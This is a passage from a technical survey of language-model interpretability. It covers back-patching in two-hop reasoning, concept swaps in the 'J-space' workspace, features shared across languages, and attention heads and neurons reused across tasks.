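They then took questions that a model got wrong although it gave both facts correctly when asked for each separately. They recorded the activation at a late layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the activation at the same token in an earlier layer. This back-patching lets the early layers use a result that the model normally computes after them.

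| Model | Layer where the bridge first appears, right answers | The same, wrong answers | Wrong answers repaired at the end of the first step (%) | Repaired at the last token (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41 | 42 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32 | 36 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39 | 47 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57 | 58 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66 | 56 |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63 | 62 |

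These repair rates use a lenient criterion, because Biran and colleagues counted a question as repaired if the intervention gave the right answer for any pair of layers. A 32-layer model has up to 496 such pairs, and some could succeed by luck. Inserting activations from unrelated questions would show how often that happens. When the answer was wrong, the bridge appeared three layers later in LLaMA 3 8B, but slightly earlier in two of the six models.

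*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) offers a different explanation, in which back-patching makes up for weak recall in the early layers and the order of the steps matters less. Back-patching should help under either explanation, so the repairs alone don't show which is correct.

Other work supports some kind of limit on depth. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes a model modified so that its lower layers can read higher-layer results from other tokens, which substantially improved accuracy on two-step questions. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on new facts can itself make the bridge appear late. The bridge's form also matters. In Qwen2.5, aligning the bridge's representation at the layer where the second step begins to read it gave accuracies of 0.57–0.59, and the representation became misaligned again in later layers. Aligning it at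 the layer where reading ends gave 0.62–0.71.

Much larger models still have this problem. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested recent DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models without letting them write out their reasoning. Although the models knew every fact, they combined two facts from memory only 37–64% of the time, and four or more at most 12% of the time. When the facts were in the prompt, they combined up to three at least 94% of the time. So the models seem to struggle mostly with recalling a new fact from an intermediate result. Writing the bridge down avoids this difficulty, because "John Lennon" then enters the model again at the first layer.

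### Controls for a claim of reuse

Suppose that removing the French feature at layer 10 lowers the logit difference by 2.5. The first control is to subtract a random vector as long as the French part of the stream. This is a fairer comparison than deleting a random direction, which removes very little because almost none of the stream lies along it. Most random vectors don't represent anything the model uses, so a stricter control is to remove another real feature of similar strength, such as "this text is formal".

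It is better to compare steering methods at settings that change the output by the same amount than at the same steering strength α, because the same α may have little effect on one model and badly disrupt another. Kaneko and colleagues matched the change in output in their steering tests. They also separated the effect of steering from the errors introduced by reconstructing activations with a dictionary, which can change the output even when α is 0.

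After removing the French direction, the researcher should check for side effects by measuring how well the model predicts English text, answers factual questions and handles Spanish. If all of these get worse, the direction probably includes more than French. As with probe labels, the best combination of layer, token and strength needs a final test on texts that weren't used to choose it.

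## Measuring how many later operations read the same representation

Each test in the previous section checks whether one later operation uses a feature. Such a test can show that layer 25 uses a French feature, but the model might still keep one copy of that feature for choosing the next word and another for answering questions about the text. To find out whether many operations share one copy, a researcher has to change a single representation and see how many different answers change. The most direct study of this kind is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026.

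### The J-space and the coordinate swap

At each layer, the J-lens gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. There are more tokens than dimensions in the stream, so a combination of enough J-lens directions can usually produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit how many directions a combination may use. They define the J-space as all the vectors that can be made by multiplying each of k J-lens directions by zero or a positive number and adding the results. They usually set k to 25 or less. The J-space part of an activation is the closest vector in the J-space, and the rest of the activation is the remainder.

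To exchange one concept for another, they use a coordinate swap. They put the directions for the two concepts into a matrix V with two columns, find how much of each direction the activation h contains, and exchange the two amounts:

c = V⁺h

h_new = h + V(swap(c) − c)

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which gives the correct amount of each direction even when the two overlap. Suppose "spider" lies along (1, 0, 0), "ant" lies along (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the stream is (3.3, 0.4, 2). A dot product with the ant direction gives 2.3, but most of that comes from the overlap with "spider". The pseudoinverse gives the actual amounts, 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant". Swapping these amounts changes the stream to (2.3, 2.4, 2). The swap doesn't change anything perpendicular to the two directions, such as the third entry.

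Gurnee and colleagues tried this on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens shows it in the middle layers. When they replaced the representation of "spider" with that of "ant" at every token, the model's top answer became 6.

### One swap, many questions

The spider example shows one operation reading the concept. To test for several, Gurnee and colleagues wrote prompts that each required a different fact about France, such as its capital, most widely spoken language or continent. They then made the same France-to-China swap in each prompt, at every token and across a band of middle layers. The model answered with China's capital, language and continent.

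The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four concepts and four questions in each category. Four concepts give 12 ordered pairs to swap, so the 16 questions produced 192 trials. A trial succeeded if the right answer for the new concept became the model's top answer, which happened in 76 trials (40%).

Doubling the size of the change raised the number to 101, but the ordinary swap is better evidence. In the spider example, a doubled change would leave −2 units of "spider" and 5.5 of "ant", amounts the model may never produce by itself.

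The success rate varied widely by category. Swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 trials, swaps between months or between animals in 34 of 96 combined, and swaps between number words in none. In most failures, the model still ranked the original answer first, often with the new one further down the list.

Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present along its J-lens direction beforehand, which makes sense because a swap can only move what is already present along that direction. This leaves two possible explanations for the number words: the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along shared directions that don't match the J-lens directions for those words.

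This is strong evidence of reuse for countries. The swap leaves most of the activation as it was, including any other record of France, yet the later operations follow the part that changed. Rewriting the prompt to say "China" would also change every answer, but it wouldn't show which part of the activation the later operations read, because it would leave no record of France.

It is less clear that the swap acts on France in particular. *JLence* repeated the experiment on smaller models and, as a control, made the same France-to-China swap in prompts about Germany. In an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, the swap changed France's capital, language, continent and currency to China's, but it also changed Germany's capital to Beijing, with a probability of 72%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the swap lowered the probability of "Berlin" from 48% to under 1%. Qwen2.5-7B was the only model to pass the control,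 with a probability of about 0.5% for "Beijing". In the other two models, several operations read the direction, but it seems to represent something closer to "European country" than to "France".

### Concepts the model works out for itself

The France prompts include the country's name, but a harder test uses concepts that the model has to infer, as with the spider. On 50 two-step factual questions, swapping the unstated concept for a random one from the same category produced the answer that matched the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

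Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the "spider" direction might contain a little of "8", so that swapping in "ant" also adds some "6". They did this by also swapping the answers directly, at different layers. If the "ant" swap worked by adding some "6", both swaps should start to work at the same depth, but the swap of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier.

Arithmetic gives even clearer evidence that later steps compute with these values. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the J-lens shows 21, then 42, then 49, at successively later layers of Opus 4.5. In Sonnet 4.5, the researchers swapped in the number 63 at two different steps:

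| Swap | Answer that became much more likely | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 21 → 63 | 133 | 63 × 2 + 7 |
| 42 → 63 | 70 | 63 + 7 |
| "doubled" → "tripled" | 70 | 21 × 3 + 7 |

63 had different effects in the two places, which suggests that the swap didn't just push the model towards some fixed output. Swapping the 4 or the 17 did almost nothing, so the first addition seems to happen elsewhere. These results also count against the idea that numbers never use the J-space, which was one explanation for the 48 failures with number words.

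All these swaps use J-lens directions, so they can't show whether the rest of the activation would have worked as well. To compare the two, Gurnee and colleagues built a difference-of-means probe for each hidden concept, using other prompts that imply the same concept. They split each probe into its J-space part, which explained 10–15% of the probe's variance, and the remainder. Then they ran the swap with each part separately on 90 two-step questions.

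| Directions swapped | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| J-space part of the probes | 61% |
| Remainder of the probes | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space amounts held at their original values | 6% |

The drop from 28% to 6% suggests that the remainder has its effect mostly through the J-space. Later layers can apparently read the remainder and write the concept back into the J-space, much as they can rebuild a deleted feature in self-repair. Holding the J-space fixed prevents this, but it also keeps the original concept there at full strength. The last row therefore shows that the J-space has more influence when the two parts conflict, but it doesn't rule out that later layers read the remainder.

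At least one task has the opposite pattern. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), swapping only the J-space part left the model's acceptance rate at 0.45–0.47, whether that part used 5 directions or 200. Swapping only the remainder reduced the rate to zero, the full effect. When the researchers split the activation with an SAE instead, swapping either part had a large effect. So important computation can happen outside the J-space, and how that computation appears to be divided depends on the method used to split the activation.

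### How widely the weights connect

Behavioural tests cover only the operations that someone writes prompts for. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also examined the model's weights to see whether many components could read J-lens directions.

J-lens readouts are useful only in a middle band of layers, about 38–92% of the way through Sonnet 4.5. The lens may simply fail in early layers, but an experiment that didn't use it found the same starting point. The researchers blended the input embeddings of two countries in varying proportions and measured how close each layer's activation was to each country's. In early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the blend. From about the 38% point, it jumped to one country or the other, with little in between.

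Within the band, about 25 J-lens directions are typically active at once, and they explain at most 10% of the activation's variance beyond what random directions would. These directions don't necessarily represent separate ideas. When the model processed a list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared in the J-lens at any point, and only one or two at any single layer. But after the first few animals in a list of 80, nearly all 80 appeared, including ones the model hadn't reached yet. The directions seem to represent the category together.

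To measure amplification, the researchers fed single directions of length 1 into the next MLP block:

gain(v) = |MLP(v)| / median |MLP(random direction)|

The gain for J-lens directions was near 1 before the band and rose to roughly 10 inside it, while the gain for the directions that individual neurons write stayed near 1 throughout. The gain is only a rough guide, because an MLP block is nonlinear and may respond differently when the direction is part of a full activation.

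A high gain could still come from a few very sensitive neurons, so another test measured how many neurons connect to J-lens directions. It compared each neuron's weights with equal numbers of J-lens directions and directions from neurons in neighbouring layers. The best match was a J-lens direction for about 15% of neurons before the band and 60–65% of neurons inside it.

This share is the paper's closest measure to a count of the operations that read a representation, but it covers the J-lens directions as a group. It would be just as high if thousands of neurons each read a different word. Most of these connections may also carry no signal on any one text. The 192-trial experiment is better evidence that several operations read the same concept, though it used only four questions per concept.

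Reuse at later tokens depends on attention, so Gurnee and colleagues also scored the attention heads in the band on how strongly they pass on J-lens directions and whether each direction still matches its own token afterwards. They ablated the highest-scoring 1% of heads and compared the results with those from ablating random heads in the same layers.

| Measure | Relay heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
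|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 J-lens tokens that survived, at the worst-affected layers | 67% | 86% |
| Positions where the predicted next token changed | 5% | 2% |

They also injected a concept into the user's message and asked the model what it had detected. Ablating the relay heads cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while ablating random heads didn't reduce it. So the relay heads are important for at least one kind of reuse at later tokens, even though ordinary next-token prediction barely depends on them.

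### Operations that ignore the swap

If every operation read the J-space, a swap should change everything the model does with a concept. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages and various tasks that depend on the passage's language, then swapped that language for another. One passage was in Spanish, and they swapped "Spanish" for "French":

| Task | Normal output | Output after the swap |
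|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the country's currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway through | Yes | Yes |

The results were similar across eight passages. The J-lens showed the name of the language about equally often in all the tasks, so reading it off the lens would not have revealed which tasks used it.

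They made this swap only at the tokens of the question. When the model continued the passage, its attention heads could still have read the original language from the passage. The heads could have done the same when the model named the language, but the swap worked in that case, so the tasks do differ. Still, the experiment doesn't show that continuing a text never uses the J-space.

Line wrapping, which depends on a running character count, is a cleaner case because the swap covered every token. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a wrapped passage, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping the forties for the sixties didn't move the line break. When the model was asked for the line's length, the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65, and when it was asked for the first letter of the length, the swap changed its answer from F to S. The model seems to copy the count into the J-space only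 when a question requires it.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the difference as flexible versus automatic use. They also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token, except those for tokens the model was likely to output next. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero, while sentiment classification and picking answers out of a text were barely affected. Translation and summarising got much worse, which few people would have predicted from the word "flexible". They suggest that an automatic task could be defined as one that doesn't need the J-space, but then the claim that automatic tasks bypass it would be true by definition. They acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will use it.

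The division may also be specific to large models. In *JLence*, the Spanish-to-French swap made models with up to 9 billion weights continue the text in French. Ablating J-lens directions in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B lowered performance on multi-step reasoning by 36%, compared with 32% for random directions. This ablation removed a fixed set of 40 directions instead of choosing them at each token, so it didn't closely replicate the original experiment. The language swap is stronger evidence, and it suggests that smaller models use the same directions for nearly everything.

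### Why a model would share directions

Neel Nanda, who wrote *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, expected something like this before seeing the results. A model that answers a multi-step question in one pass has to keep intermediate results in the residual stream, because later layers can get them only from there. If many circuits write the concept "basketball" and many others read it, the simplest arrangement is for all of them to use the same direction. With ten circuits writing it and ten reading it, separate formats could require 100 different connections, while a shared format requires each circuit to learn only one direction.

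This argument doesn't apply to every feature. Nanda points out that if only one circuit reads what another writes, there is no reason for the two to use the shared direction. The character count in line wrapping might be an example.

The argument also doesn't explain why the shared directions are related to output tokens. Nanda guesses that training has to settle on some direction, and outputting the word for a concept is one of the most common things a model does with that concept. Each training example may push the direction in a somewhat arbitrary way, but the pushes towards the word's output direction add up over many examples, while the others tend to cancel out.

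Nanda finds the evidence for a shared working memory convincing, but also considers a simpler explanation for the two-step results. The model might represent a general "Frenchness" and add "capital city" to it to get Paris, without using France as a separate step. If so, swapping France and swapping Paris should work about equally well. In the Claude models, swapping the intermediate concept worked better in the expected layers, but in the replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer worked better. Nanda suspects that the replication's questions were too easy and relied on closely related pairs such as France and Paris. That may be right, but until someone repeats the test with harder questions, the two-step result rests mainly on the Claude results.

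The other replication results were mixed. Swapping the item that Qwen was about to name had a weak but positive effect. Qwen's middle band of layers was less clearly defined than Claude's and looked more like two or three overlapping bands. Nanda is also less sure of the paper's more detailed claims about structure, some of which may have other explanations or may not hold in other models.

The J-lens directions are also only approximations of the ones the model uses. Removing an approximate direction leaves part of the concept behind, and adding one also adds its error. Gurnee and colleagues found a sign of this in the early part of the band, where the SAE latents most closely aligned with the J-space had an even higher MLP gain than the J-lens directions. Those latents may therefore be closer to the directions the model shares.

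The J-lens covers only single-token concepts, which limits swaps as well as readouts. "Tchaikovsky" takes several tokens, so a J-lens swap can't replace him with Beethoven as the composer of *Swan Lake*. The same swap worked with the template lens, which has directions for whole words, and the model changed the composer's nationality from Russian to German. Failed J-lens swaps are therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't share a concept.

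Models differ in which strings they treat as single tokens. Qwen's vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases, and Nanda's team found tokens meaning "what does this mean" in the J-lens when the model read ambiguous sentences. Steering against these tokens made the model miss puns and wordplay more often, though ablating them had little effect. Nanda calls these results preliminary.

J-lens readouts also don't show how concepts are related, but the J-space itself might still represent these relations. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) uses interventions to test whether the J-space represents roles, such as which of two animals bit the other. It includes controls to distinguish a real absence of roles from a failure to detect them.

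### The comparison with the brain

Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space a "global workspace", after a theory of consciousness. In this theory, the brain has many specialised processors that mostly work separately, and information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to all of them. Whether the J-space resembles this is separate from whether later layers share representations, and the swaps would be just as good evidence of sharing if the theory were wrong about brains. Nanda accepts the working-memory claim but takes no strong position on the analogy. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences.

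Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, are enthusiastic but list several differences. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they and their colleagues (2026) note that human working memory usually holds three or four items, while the J-space has about 25 active directions, though they accept that these may represent far fewer ideas. Their theory also predicts dedicated neurons with long-range connections, while the J-space uses the same units as everything else in the stream.

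Dehaene and colleagues also expect information to enter the workspace all at once or not at all, which they call ignition. The first draft of the paper had no good test of this, but they acknowledge that the later experiment with blended countries shows an all-or-none transition.

The brain keeps information in its workspace active through loops between regions. A standard transformer has no such loops within a single pass, but it also needs them less because attention can retrieve anything that a lower layer computed at an earlier token.

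## Testing whether a feature is shared across languages and tasks

The France-to-China swaps showed that the model can use one representation of a country to answer several questions in English. They didn't show whether it would use the same representation to answer a question in French.

### How to run the comparison

1. Choose contexts that need the same feature but have little else in common. An English sentence and its French translation share an alphabet and often names, so a Chinese translation makes a harder test.
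2. Record which latents are active in each context, or which attention heads and neurons affect the answer.
3. Measure the overlap, and compare it with the overlap between unrelated contexts of the same kind.
4. Transplant the feature from one context to the other by activation patching, and check that the output changes as predicted.

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union:

overlap = number found in both contexts / number found in either

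Suppose every text activates 100 latents at layer 10 and another 100 at layer 20. The table compares an English text with its French translation and with an unrelated French text.

| | Layer 10 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents shared with the translation | 60 | 40 |
| Overlap with the translation | 60/140 = 43% | 40/160 = 25% |
| Latents shared with the unrelated text | 57 | 5 |
| Overlap with the unrelated text | 57/143 = 40% | 5/195 = 3% |

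The evidence of shared meaning is much better at layer 20 than at layer 10. Layer 10 looks more multilingual without the baseline, but nearly all of its shared latents also fire on a French text about a different topic, so they probably respond to things like commas and the start of a paragraph.

The baseline texts should also match the other texts in length. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found that the overlap between translations rises as the texts get longer. Longer texts may simply collect more stray activations. To test this, they compared single sentences from English paragraphs and their French translations. The last sentences overlapped more than the first, even though they were not longer on average. For unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first. This suggests that the model builds a fuller representation as it processes more text,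 so short prompts may understate how much it shares across languages. Jermyn and Gurnee present the result as preliminary.

### One antonym in three languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt 'The opposite of "small" is "' in English, French and Chinese. The three attribution graphs looked alike. Latents for smallness and for antonyms led to latents for largeness, while separate latents tracked the language and helped determine the output word.

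The researchers picked out 27 latents that seemed multilingual. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The pruning threshold may explain some of that gap, but a latent can also be active in three languages and matter much less in one of them.

They then changed one part of the computation at a time:

| Part changed | Latents inserted | Output |
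|---|---|---|
| Antonym to synonym | Synonym latents from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| "Small" to "hot" | Heat latents from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | Latents that detect another language | The antonym in the new language |

These transplants are much better evidence of sharing than the 20 active latents, because later layers might not use some of those latents in Chinese. For English latents to produce a Chinese synonym, later layers have to use them while processing Chinese and combine them with information about the prompt's language.

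The synonym transplant, though, required unnaturally high activations. The latents were set to six times their activation in the English synonym prompt, and the transplant began to work at about four times in all three languages. If the latents were mainly English features, the other two languages should have needed higher activations than English did.

The transplants show that the English latents are sufficient in Chinese, but not that they are necessary. Removing them from the Chinese prompt would test that.

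Lindsey and colleagues also measured overlap on paragraphs about many topics, using unrelated paragraphs in the same pair of languages as the baseline. Latents near the beginning and end of the model were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle were shared more. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more latents across languages than a smaller model did, and the difference was largest for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the pairs that don't share an alphabet.

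### Shared grammar

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for features shared across 23 languages. They trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, and trained linear probes for concepts such as gender, number and tense. For each language and concept, they selected the 32 autoencoder latents that most influenced the probe.

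Languages shared up to 50% of these latents for the same concept. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. As a baseline, different concepts shared 13.9% of their multilingual latents on average. But singular and masculine shared 40.6%, because many languages mark both on the same word. The 50% is a maximum, so comparing it with the 13.9% average exaggerates the difference.

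Removing the multilingual latents cut the probes' accuracy in Llama to 61%, which is near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of them cut it to 64%, so a small set of latents carries most of what the probes use. This doesn't show that the model itself uses these latents, because the probes read the edited layer directly.

Brinkmann and colleagues changed a single latent while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the targeted feature of the translation (tense, number or gender) and rarely affected the other two. The researchers had to tune the strength of the change for each concept and language, often beyond the latent's natural range. Some latents with a large effect on the probe had little effect on the generated text.

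### Does sharing depend on English?

Most large models see far more English than anything else, so their shared features might really be English features that other languages borrow. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested this by training their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The share of English ranged from 20% to 90%. They then trained a cross-layer transcoder for each model and scored its latents:

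score = −Σ p_l log p_l / log 5

Here p_l is the share of a latent's activity that falls in language l. A latent that fires equally often in all five languages scores 1, one that fires equally often in two scores 0.43, and one that fires in a single language scores 0.

In the 12-layer models, the average score rose from the early layers to the middle and fell again towards the end, regardless of how much of the training data was English. A model trained only on the other four languages had the same pattern, with its peak at layers 5 and 6, so English isn't necessary for shared middle layers. The pattern was absent in a 4-layer model, which may be too shallow for it.

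However, a latent for commas could also score close to 1, so a high average shows only that the latents aren't tied to one language, not that they represent meaning. The attribution graphs are better evidence, because they show multilingual groups of latents in the middle layers contributing to particular predictions.

Harrasse and colleagues found a few latents near the output that fire on at least half of the tokens in one language. When they turned these off and inserted another language's latents, words in that language moved up the model's ranking of possible next words. They usually had to make further changes to get exactly the right word.

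### Do the middle layers lean towards English?

A model can share features across languages and still keep them closer to English than to other languages. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) started the debate about this with *Do Llamas Work in English?*, which applied the logit lens to Llama-2 models, whose training text was about 90% English. In one example, the model had to translate the French word "fleur" into Chinese. In the first half of the layers, the lens showed neither the right Chinese word nor its English equivalent. The probability of "flower" then rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end.

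Wendler and colleagues preferred the explanation that the middle layers represent concepts, which happen to lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. Another possibility is that the model translates into English, computes the answer and translates back. The logit lens can't distinguish between these explanations because it displays every vector as words, so a language-neutral representation of a flower would still appear as whichever word is nearest.

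Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied several methods to the same activations and found that the results depended heavily on which one they used. The logit lens showed a clear bias towards English. A method that checks which language's typical activations a vector most resembles found much less evidence of English and more of the text's language. The tuned lens also found more evidence of the text's language, but its training to match the final output could be enough to produce that result.

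Results also depend on which model is tested. Bayazit and colleagues used translation prompts that involved no English and found that English words were prominent in Llama-2, less prominent in Aya-23, and least prominent in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. Models can also lean towards languages other than English. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) reports that when an audio model processed English clips with English prompts, 52.6% of the top words in its middle layers were English and 38.5% were Chinese.

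Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, dispute the idea that middle layers are language-neutral. They took 400,000 sentences, each available in Spanish, Portuguese and French, and averaged the activations of Llama 3.2 1B over each sentence. 98–99% of the Spanish and Portuguese sentences were closest to the average for their own language at layers 1, 8 and 16.

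That rules out layers that discard the language, but it doesn't rule out shared features. Suppose a French sentence is stored as 3 units of "flower" plus 2 of "French", and its Spanish translation as 3 units of "flower" plus 2 of "Spanish". The two languages form separate clusters, but a later layer can still read "flower" along the same direction in both. The antonym experiment is consistent with this, since Lindsey and colleagues could change the language without changing the meaning.

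The middle layers most plausibly represent shared concepts alongside the language of the text, and English is often the default for output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the multilingual latents for largeness often had stronger direct connections to "large" and "big" than to the equivalent words in other languages. A larger share of English in the training data probably strengthens this default. In the models of Harrasse and colleagues, the overlap between other languages' features and English ones rose from 77% to 84% as that share grew.

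Sharing features across languages may affect how well models reason in languages other than English. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), hidden reasoning was more closely aligned with English in languages with a lot of training data than in languages with little. For languages in between, such as Thai, the alignment was stronger when the model got the answer right. This is only a correlation, and easier problems could produce both the stronger alignment and the right answers.

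### Induction heads

Tasks can share components as well as features. The standard example is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. In the earlier "Aunt Sally" example, it would copy "Sally" after the second "Aunt".

At every position, a head in an earlier layer records the preceding token, so the position of "Sally" carries the information "preceded by Aunt". When the model reaches the second "Aunt", the induction head uses this information to attend to that position and copy "Sally".

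Because the rule doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, researchers can detect these heads with a repeated sequence of random tokens, where only the repetition predicts the next token. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) used this test on GPT-2 Medium and found that some of the same heads contribute to quite different tasks. For example, in "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", induction heads attend from the second "17" to the "32", and later MLP blocks make numbers above 32 more likely. The heads do the same copying as in the "Aunt Sally" example, but here the model needs the copied number for a comparison.

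### Two tasks that share most of their heads

In their paper, Merullo and colleagues mainly compare two tasks. In the name task from the section on interventions, the model must work out that John gave the milk to Mary. The other task lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. Both require the model to notice a repeated word and then copy one item from a short list.

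Patching individual connections between heads identified 32 heads that matter for at least one of the tasks, 25 of which (78%) matter for both. The model uses mostly the same heads in both tasks to detect the repeated word and to copy the answer. The main difference is in the heads that act between these two steps. In the name task, "inhibition heads" steer the copying heads' attention away from certain words, while in the colour task other heads steer it towards certain words.

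Merullo and colleagues also analysed two comparison tasks. The year task shared 4 of its 18 components (22%) with the colour task, and a task about capital cities shared 4 of its 16 (25%). These percentages understate the contrast with the 78% overlap because they leave out the colour task's other heads. Both are about 10% when measured as intersection over union, as the 78% was.

On the colour questions, GPT-2 Medium always chose one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active on this task, but they spread their attention over all three colours. Merullo and colleagues forced three of these heads to attend to the two wrong colours. They did the same with a fourth head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. With these changes, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

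The researchers used the right answer to decide where the heads should attend, so that jump is less impressive than it looks. Changing only the head that directly lowers scores was enough to raise accuracy to 78.1%. Better evidence comes from later layers, where the copying heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the name task. The connection between the two kinds of head therefore works in both tasks, even though the unmodified model uses it poorly in one.

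This overlap may not hold in larger models. The two tasks shared five of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task's output in GPT-2 Large, but none in GPT-2 XL. However, several of the XL heads that mattered for the name task also copied answers in the colour task. Larger models may have several heads for the same job, so different tasks can use the same method with different heads.

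### An addition latent outside arithmetic

Lindsey and colleagues found a more surprising case of reuse in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The latent for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, which came up earlier, helps the model add 36 and 59, but it also fires in texts that contain no explicit sum:

- In a table of astronomical measurements, each measurement lasts 38 or 39 minutes. The latent fires when one starts at minute 6 and the model has to predict that it ends at minute 45.
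- In a table of costs, it fires when the next figure comes from adding 8,970 to 26,880 or so.
- In an academic citation, it fires when the model has to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal began ends in 9, so the year of volume 36 ends in 5.

In the citation example, the researchers replaced the latent with one for adding two numbers ending in 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. This shows that the latent isn't active on citations merely by accident.

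A reused latent can still have different effects in different contexts. The latents for 4 + 5 push the model to output 9 both in a plain sum and in "(4 + 5) * 3". In the second problem, where other latents indicate that a multiplication follows, the latents for 4 + 5 also feed the steps that lead to 27. A count of active latents would show that both problems use the latents for 4 + 5, but not that 9 is the answer in one and an intermediate step in the other.

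The inhibition heads are a starker example because they help with the name task but slightly hurt the unmodified model in the colour task. Replacing their normal output in the colour task improved the score for the right answer by 1–3%.

### When similar tasks use separate circuits

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared ten tasks in five models. They identified the connections between heads and MLP blocks that matter most for each task. Then they tested whether the connections for task B are enough to do task A. They ran a prompt from task A and replaced the signal on every other connection with the one from a "corrupted" prompt, a version of the same task with a different answer. The score is:

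faithfulness = (mixed − corrupted) / (normal − corrupted)

Each term measures how strongly the model's output favors the right answer. If this value is 4 on the normal prompt, −4 on the corrupted one and 2 in the mixed run, the faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75.

Changing the instruction changed the circuit even when the expression stayed the same. Calculating "2 * 1 + 3" used different connections from spelling it out in words. Two tasks that seem to need similar parsing also used different connections. One was to identify which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first, and the other was to answer questions about the structure of short sentences such as "many students study". Sums written in digits and sums written in words, however, used similar circuits.

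This test transfers a list of connections rather than the signals they carry. The same connection could carry a number in one task and a noun in another, so the test gives weaker evidence about shared features than the antonym transplants do.

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, found much less sharing between digits and words. They took the 1% of MLP neurons that mattered most for sums in digits in each of 13 models, and compared them with the top 1% for the same sums in words.

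| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

An overlap of 0.145 means that the two formats share only about a quarter of their top neurons. But two random sets of 1% of the neurons would overlap by about 0.005, so even the Italian figure is around 14 times the chance level. Whether these circuits count as shared depends on whether we compare them with chance or with complete overlap.

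Models with more overlap between the neurons used for digits and those used for English words were also better at the English sums, with a correlation of 0.75. On individual problems, a model that hardly used its digit neurons almost always got the answer wrong. Using them made a right answer more likely but didn't guarantee it. De Varda and colleagues caution that two formats can use the same neurons without performing the same computation.

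The size of the circuit affects the result too. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared sums written as symbols, code and word problems. The highest-ranked neurons were shared across all three formats, and lower-ranked ones were increasingly specific to one format. The same model can therefore look more or less modular depending on the cut-off, so it is better to report the overlap at several circuit sizes.

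Two tasks can also overlap because their answers take the same form. If both end in "yes" or "no", they may share only the last few steps. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own comparison, where positive transfer between tasks could reflect shared handling of the answer rather than shared weighing of evidence. Using a task with a number as its answer and another with a name would remove that explanation.
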